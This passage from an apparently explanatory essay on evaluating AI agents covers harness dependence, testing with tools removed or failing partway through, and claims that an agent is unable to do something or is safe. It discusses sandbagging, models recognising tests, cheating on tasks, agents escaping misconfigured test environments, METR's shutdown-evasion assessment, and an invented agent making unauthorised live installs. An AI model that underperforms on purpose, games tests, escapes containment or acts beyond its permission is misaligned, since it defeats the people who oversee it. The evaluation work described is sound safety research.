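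*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports something closer to a real loss of unaided ability. On a task that required writing one missing function, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 52.9 without a harness, while a version fine-tuned for the harness SWE-agent scored 5.9. Inside a harness with ten steps, the original scored 0 and the fine-tuned version scored 24.5. The fine-tuned version may still be able to write the function but have learned to respond with tool calls instead. Reading its failed answers would help show whether that happened.

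Training with an aid can also improve unaided performance. The tool-trained model in *Toolformer* did better at arithmetic with its tools disabled than the original model did.

Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, distinguish a decline in the model itself from a growing mismatch between the model and its harness. They alternated between training a model on a text game of household chores and training a second model to write the harness. The success rate first rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 31.5%. To find out why, they tested an earlier and a later version of the first model, both with the same fixed harness and without it.

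| Model | Without the learned harness | With it | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 |
| Later version | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 |
| Change | −34.5 | −47.5 | −13.0 |

The model's score fell by 47.5 points with the harness and by 34.5 without it. The other 13 points were lost because the harness became more harmful. In one game, the later model had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. It finished in 14 turns without the harness but ran out of turns with it, because the harness failed to record that the sponge was clean and kept sending the model back to wash it.

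This is good evidence that both kinds of loss occurred in that training run, but weaker evidence about why the model itself declined. Wu and colleagues present training under bad guidance as a cause, which is plausible. A model trained without a learned harness reached 89.5%, so training on the game does not always cause a collapse.

More varied training may reduce dependence on one harness. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's own report, attributes the model's similar performance across harnesses to training with varied tools and environments. Liu and Han provide some independent support. The model's results on their larger task set rule out a difference of more than about 3 points between any two of three harnesses. But Nex-N1 was also trained on records in several formats and still did badly in two harnesses.

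The training method may matter too. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compares models that imitated recorded work with models that practised on tasks and received rewards. In an unfamiliar harness, a model trained by imitation produced a valid submission in 17.7% of attempts, compared with 83.9% for one trained by practice.

### More correct answers, weaker arguments

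A tool can also change how a model solves problems while the tool is available. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, gave seven models 1,000 competition mathematics problems, with and without a Python interpreter. They chose problems for which code helps but does not supply the whole solution. For example, a model might have to find the minimum of an expression and prove that nothing smaller is possible. With the interpreter, it may evaluate the expression for many inputs, report the smallest result and leave out the proof.

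On average, the interpreter raised the share of correct answers from 37.8% to 43.3%. But solutions with correct answers left out more of the steps in a reference solution, 48.8% compared with 46.2% without the interpreter. GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the solution written without the interpreter in 52.4% of comparisons. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call the underlying behavior "tool-induced myopia".

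The two headline figures come from different models. With the interpreter, o4-mini gained the most accuracy, 19.3 points, and the judge slightly preferred its solutions to those it wrote unaided. Claude Opus 4 gained the second most, 12.5 points, and the judge clearly preferred its solutions with the interpreter. The judge's preference for unaided solutions was strongest for GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell slightly with the interpreter. The results therefore do not show that larger gains in accuracy come with larger losses in reasoning.

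The quality gap generally widened as models made more tool calls, but harder problems may lead to both more calls and weaker arguments. The analysis covers only correct answers, so the solutions written with the tool may also include solutions to harder problems that the model could not solve alone.

Even if the effect is real, it occurs within a task, and a model that starts afresh without the interpreter writes fuller arguments again. To check whether the effect carries over, a tester could remove the interpreter after ten problems and compare the later solutions with those from runs that never had it.

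### Removing help by degrees

An agent usually cannot act without its harness, so comparing its performance with and without the whole harness shows little about which parts of the work the model can do. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* instead shifts work from the harness to the model in stages. In its test, the agent has to collect trade records page by page from a simulated service, which sometimes fails, sends duplicates or mixes in rows of totals.

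| Level | Work done by the harness | Work left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retries, fetches every page, removes duplicates and totals, submits | Filling in a few fields |
| L1 | Fetches the pages and writes the final file | Whether to retry or skip after a failure |
| L2 | None of these steps | All of them |

At L0, agents using Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. At L2, eight models ranged from 0.974 to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had to replace the grader for this comparison because the original checked mainly the format and gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. The models still tied at L0 with the new grader because the harness did the work for all of them.

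Averages at L2 also hid differences between models' worst runs. GPT-4o had the fifth-best average but scored 0 in its worst run, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787.

A score of 0 at L2 is ambiguous because the model must also write out the whole cleaned list, and a weak model may fail at that after making sensible decisions. L1 was meant to remove this ambiguity by leaving only the decision to retry or skip. But the models never chose to skip in 120 episodes, so L1 could not show whether they were judging each failure or always retrying. Before using a level like this, a tester can run simple scripts that always retry or always skip. If the choice doesn't affect the score, or one choice is always better, the decision needs redesigning.

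For the login agent, the harness might run the project's tests after every edit in the first stage, only remind the model to run them in the second, and do neither in the third. A sharp drop in performance between two stages shows which kind of help the agent depended on.

### Making a tool fail midway

The trade-data service fails during the task, and the prompt does not describe the failures, so the agent cannot prepare for them. These failures mostly test whether an agent can recover from short faults, where retrying is the right response. If a service stays down, retrying wastes the agent's remaining steps.

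To test the effect of a lasting search failure, a tester can save the login agent's state at step 10 and continue from it twice, once with search working and once with every search returning an error. The tester also runs the agent without search from the start. Suppose the agent repairs 80% of bugs with search throughout, 65% without search and 55% when search fails at step 10. Losing search midway then lowers the repair rate by 10 points more than never having it, perhaps because the agent kept retrying or had built its plan around a page it could no longer open. If the agent instead repairs 70% after the failure, what it found in the first ten steps helped more than the disruption hurt.

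The tester should repeat the test with the tool failing at several different points, because losing search may not matter once the agent has found the cause of the bug. A tool that returns outdated results without an error needs a separate test, since the agent has to notice the fault before it can respond.

### When unaided performance matters

Performance without a tool matters to a company in proportion to how often the tool will be unavailable. If an agent succeeds at rate $W$ with the tool and $U$ without it, and the tool is down for a share $d$ of tasks, its overall success rate is

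$$(1-d)\,W + d\,U.$$

Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time with search and 30% without, and another succeeds 86% of the time with search and 70% without. The second is better only if search is down for more than about 9% of tasks. A company with a reliable search service should choose the first, unless a failure during an outage would be especially harmful. If outages tend to begin partway through a task, $U$ should come from the test in which the tool fails midway.

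Unaided ability can also help an agent notice when a tool is wrong. A model that can estimate a sum may catch a calculator call with a misplaced decimal point. But a model may be able to do the sum and still accept the tool's wrong answer, so the direct test is to make the tool return wrong results and count how many the agent catches.

A company that plans to move a model to another harness should test the model in that harness. An unaided score is a poor substitute. The 7-billion-parameter model that scored 52.9 alone scored 0 inside the harness, where the prompt gave the file's location but not its contents.

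Unaided performance is irrelevant to many claims. If the login agent will always be able to run the project's tests, its score without them describes a situation its users will not face. A researcher may still want that score as part of an ablation, to learn what the tests contribute, but a low score would not mean the agent is worse at its job.

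## Tests meant to show that an agent is unable or safe

Taking away an agent's search tool shows how much the agent depended on it, but not what the agent could do with a better tool. The effect of better tools matters when a developer claims that nobody can use its model to break into a hospital's network. A company may also claim that an agent will not do something it is able to do, such as delete a customer's database. A test score supports these negative claims much less directly than it supports a positive one, such as the claim that an agent can repair bugs.

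### Why a failure shows less than a success

Let $p(m,h)$ be the success rate of model $m$ in harness $h$, and let $H$ be the set of harnesses that people might realistically build for it. The most that anyone could get from the model is

$$P(m) = \max_{h \in H} p(m,h).$$

A tester tries one harness, $h_0$, or a few. Because $p(m,h_0) \le P(m)$, the true success rate in that harness is only a lower bound on what the model can do. An agent that succeeds in a clumsy harness has shown the ability, provided it did the work itself and did not find the answer online. An agent that fails may still succeed in a different harness. For example, a tester who ran MiniMax M3 only in Pi CLI might have concluded that the model could not plan over long histories, although it planned well over them in Codex.

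### From "it failed our test" to "it cannot do this"

To conclude from a failed test that nobody could use the agent for some activity, a tester needs at least five premises:

1. The agent failed because the tasks were hard, and the real activity is at least as hard.
2. Its tools and harness were at least as good as those an outsider could provide.
3. It had as many tokens, as much time and as many attempts as an outsider would allow.
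4. The model made a full effort.
5. Nothing will improve the agent's performance while people rely on the result.

If a tester is 90% sure of each premise, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is 59%. The conclusion could still be true if one premise failed, but the test would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

In late 2025, METR assessed whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, or other models that OpenAI might develop within six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive independently by acquiring resources and evading shutdown. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It concluded that both dangers were unlikely.

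METR read failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks, some of which were ambiguous or relied on tools the agent lacked. Excluding these tasks raised the evaluated model's time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's rose by the same proportion, about 28%, so the faulty tasks did not distort the comparison between the two models. They matter more for a claim that an agent is unable to do something, because that claim depends on the absolute time horizon.

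METR also argues that real work is harder than its tests. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent could run itself for months in a hostile environment, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could carry out activities that resemble a benchmark. For instance, someone looking for a flaw in a published program can work on a private copy and check each result automatically.

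With OpenAI's own Codex harness, METR estimated a time horizon below one hour, although the task sets were not identical. A tester who had used only Codex would therefore have reported less than half of METR's main estimate. METR thought some other harness might give a higher result, but that this was unlikely to change its conclusions.

In later results on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than six times as high in NVIDIA's harness as in the official one. Some of that gain may come from work the harness did for the model. This matters for claims about the model's own ability to learn, but not for claims about what an outsider could achieve with the whole agent.

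An outsider can also help the agent by supplying a step that it keeps getting wrong, and a test of the agent alone does not measure this help. Uplift studies measure how much more people can do with AI than with an alternative such as an internet search. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on these studies in November 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.

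METR set a budget of 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. This is good evidence that more tokens would not have helped much on those tasks. On cyber tasks, however, the UK's AI Security Institute found higher success rates with larger budgets, in work cited by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. Testers therefore need to check where the gains level off for each kind of task.

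The number of attempts matters too. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded half the time on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes. A logistic curve through those two points, drawn against the logarithm of task length, gives a success rate of roughly 16% on 20-hour tasks. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - (1-0.16)^{10} \approx 0.83.$$

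This figure is probably too high, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. But it shows why a 50% time horizon can understate the danger when someone can easily retry and recognise a success. The 50% horizon is more suitable for an agent that has to avoid detection, since one failure could end the attempt.

A model might perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. METR found no evidence of this in an OpenAI model's written reasoning, and the results fitted the trend for earlier models, but METR describes its evidence as weak. It also relied on OpenAI's assurances that nobody had suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not independently verify these assurances.

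Low effort can have more ordinary causes. Some models' scores rose near the token limit because the harness reminded them to submit, so they had apparently done the work but not submitted it. A model may also refuse a dangerous task because of its safeguards, which shows nothing about its ability. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently give US government evaluators versions with these safeguards reduced or removed. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and the International Network warns that a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

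To account for later improvement, METR extended the trend in OpenAI's models and put the worst case at 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered even 20 hours too short for either danger. The forecast, which has now expired, assumed no major breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

Repeating the same test may not be enough to renew such a forecast. METR combined the best result by any agent on each task and got a time horizon of about 10 hours, a rough guide to the longest horizon its tasks could measure, and the worst-case forecast was already longer than that. How cheating is scored also mattered more as models improved. Counting successful cheating would have raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 3 hours 50 minutes, which METR says would not have changed its conclusions. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, counting it moved the estimate from well below 20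 hours to far above it.

An agent with external memory can improve even if nobody changes the model or the harness. The login agent may fail at a task in its first week and succeed in its tenth because its notes now describe the repository. A tester who runs the agent only with an empty memory store can therefore claim inability only for agents that start the task with an empty store. To support a broader claim, the tester would have to repeat the test with the kind of notes that would accumulate in use.

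### Whether safe behaviour lasts

A claim that an agent is safe depends on how it usually behaves and on its rare failures, so its best performance is the wrong thing to measure. If an agent commits no violation in $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 runs without a violation, the true violation rate could still be about 1%. A company that gives the agent 10,000 tasks a month could then see about 100 violations a month, even if conditions stayed the same as in the tests.

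A run's starting state includes the notes, files and services that the agent can reach, and these change in practice. A test with an empty memory and no network estimates the violation rate for only one starting state.

Blocking the network can completely hide an agent's tendency. Liu and Han's offline tests could not have revealed that the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched published fixes far more often than the Claude models did. The closest evidence on memory is about accuracy. Xiang and colleagues' models gave wrong answers after reading a user's mistaken belief, which shows that stored text can change what a model does, but not that it leads to harmful actions.

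Results from several harnesses do not settle whether safety rankings carry over from one harness to another. The reliability estimate in *Safety Under Scaffolding* is so imprecise that the rankings might carry over well or not at all.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, reports over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Agents often coped well with faults such as timeouts, but could fail or act differently when an instruction was reworded. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while an overall measure of consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failure hardly improved. In transcripts of simulated customer service, the most common rule violation was an incorrect charge or refund. Notes change the text that a model receives, so an agent that is sensitive to wording may well behave differently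 as its notes accumulate, though the researchers did not test this directly.

Agents do worse in real use than on benchmarks, and METR and the Princeton researchers draw different lessons from this. METR finds it reassuring, because agents that struggle in messy conditions are less likely to carry out a long and dangerous plan. The Princeton researchers see a warning, because an agent that does well on a benchmark may make serious mistakes in use. Both can be right, since an agent can be too unreliable to survive on its own and still delete a database by accident. A test that shows an agent is unable to carry out a dangerous plan therefore doesn't necessarily show that it is safe to use.

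A tester can vary an agent's memory and tools together to find out whether a safety result lasts. In an invented example, the owner of the login project once allowed the agent to install an urgent fix on the live website without review, and the agent recorded in its memory that it may do so. The tester counts unauthorised installations per 1,000 runs.

| | No network | Working connection to a website |
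|---|---|---|
| Empty memory | 0 | 2 |
| Six months of notes | 0 | 30 |

The agent usually asks for permission when it doesn't have the notes, and it has nowhere to install the fix when it doesn't have a connection. An offline test with notes would therefore reveal nothing, and a connected test with empty memory would reveal only a small part of the problem, so the tester needs to provide both notes and working tools. The test should use a copy of the website so that a violation harms nobody.

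Old notes may also make the test more convincing to the model. If a repository has years of history but its notes file is empty, the model might infer that the task is artificial, and the agent could then behave more carefully than it would in use. A tester would have to measure this effect before relying on it.

### Realistic access and containment

An agent with more realistic access can do more harm during a test. In 2026, developers disclosed that agents in misconfigured evaluations had reached real systems outside the test environment. Such an escape is also evidence of capability, because the agent succeeded under conditions meant to prevent it. This holds even if the agent had earlier failed a planned test of the same ability.

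In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that testers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend giving agents only the access their tasks need, discarding each environment after one use, and routing permitted network traffic through a monitored gateway. Testers should try to defeat these controls before relying on them. After an incident, they should check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agent.

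Some of this advice conflicts with the conditions a realistic safety test needs. Discarding the environment after each run prevents an agent from leaving behind a program that restarts later, but also deletes the notes whose effects the tester wants to study. As a compromise, the tester can copy only the notes file from the old environment, inspect it and load it into a new one, so that the agent keeps its memory but loses everything else it changed. This works less well when the memory is a database too large for anyone to read in full.

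Limiting the network causes a similar problem. The login agent may need only a package store and a copy of the website, and the tester can provide both locally. But the tester cannot realistically use local copies to test an agent meant to research any topic on the open web. A frozen collection of pages can show how the agent handles malicious or misleading text, but not whether it would misuse an account on a live site. To test for misuse, the tester can build imitation services that accept payments or messages without passing them on. The result depends on how closely the imitations match the real services and on whether the agent notices the difference.

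The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. National Law Review explains that an action counts as instructed if an adversary directed it, for example through text planted for the agent to read. If the login agent bypassed a control because it misapplied its own old note, that could be a control incident, but it would not be one if an attacker had written the note. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but a company that asks whether its agent is safe with accumulated notes should count both cases.

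### What official guidance asks for

Three official texts address how testers should bring out a model's abilities, and they differ in force and scope.

| Text | Status | Elicitation | Tools and network | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft of January 2026, voluntary | Includes performance optimisation among its design principles | Treats internet access as an especially important choice | Covered |
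| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025, optional | At least state of the art | Must suit likely misusers and expected use | Covered through expected use |
| International Network's best practice | Completed in July 2026, voluntary | Documented experiments on separate tasks | Internet off where it is not essential | Mostly left to other guidance |

NIST AI 800-2 was still a draft when the International Network cited it in July 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March and calls the practices preliminary. The draft, as quoted in the Princeton comment, says that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on "best- or worst-case behavior". According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft also advises testers to qualify their claims and not to generalise beyond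 what a benchmark covers.

The EU text is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they may use other methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

The code places the strongest requirement of the three on developers who sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as requiring elicitation that minimises both underestimation of a model's abilities and deception by the model, and that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. The measures it lists include the harness, tools, further training and the amount of computation per answer, which correspond closely to the premises about tools, budget and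 effort. The existing developer practices it notes include flexible token limits in cyber tests and counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

The International Network suggests exploring with two to five tasks, adjusting prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and saving the other 20% to 30% for the final result. This keeps testers from tuning an agent to the tasks that produce its reported score. But a benchmark of 100 tasks may leave only 25 for the final test, and an agent that fails all 25 could still have a success rate as high as 11% on such tasks. The Network says the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tasks matters more.

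The Network's document excludes tests of agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It refers readers to NIST, METR and others on harnesses and test environments. An evaluator who follows its advice closely could therefore carefully estimate how well a model answers questions without learning whether an agent with that model is safe to leave running.

The code's reference to expected use may be the most relevant official requirement for agents with memory. If a developer expects customers to run an agent for months with its own notes and live network access, a test that starts with an empty memory and no network access does not match that use.
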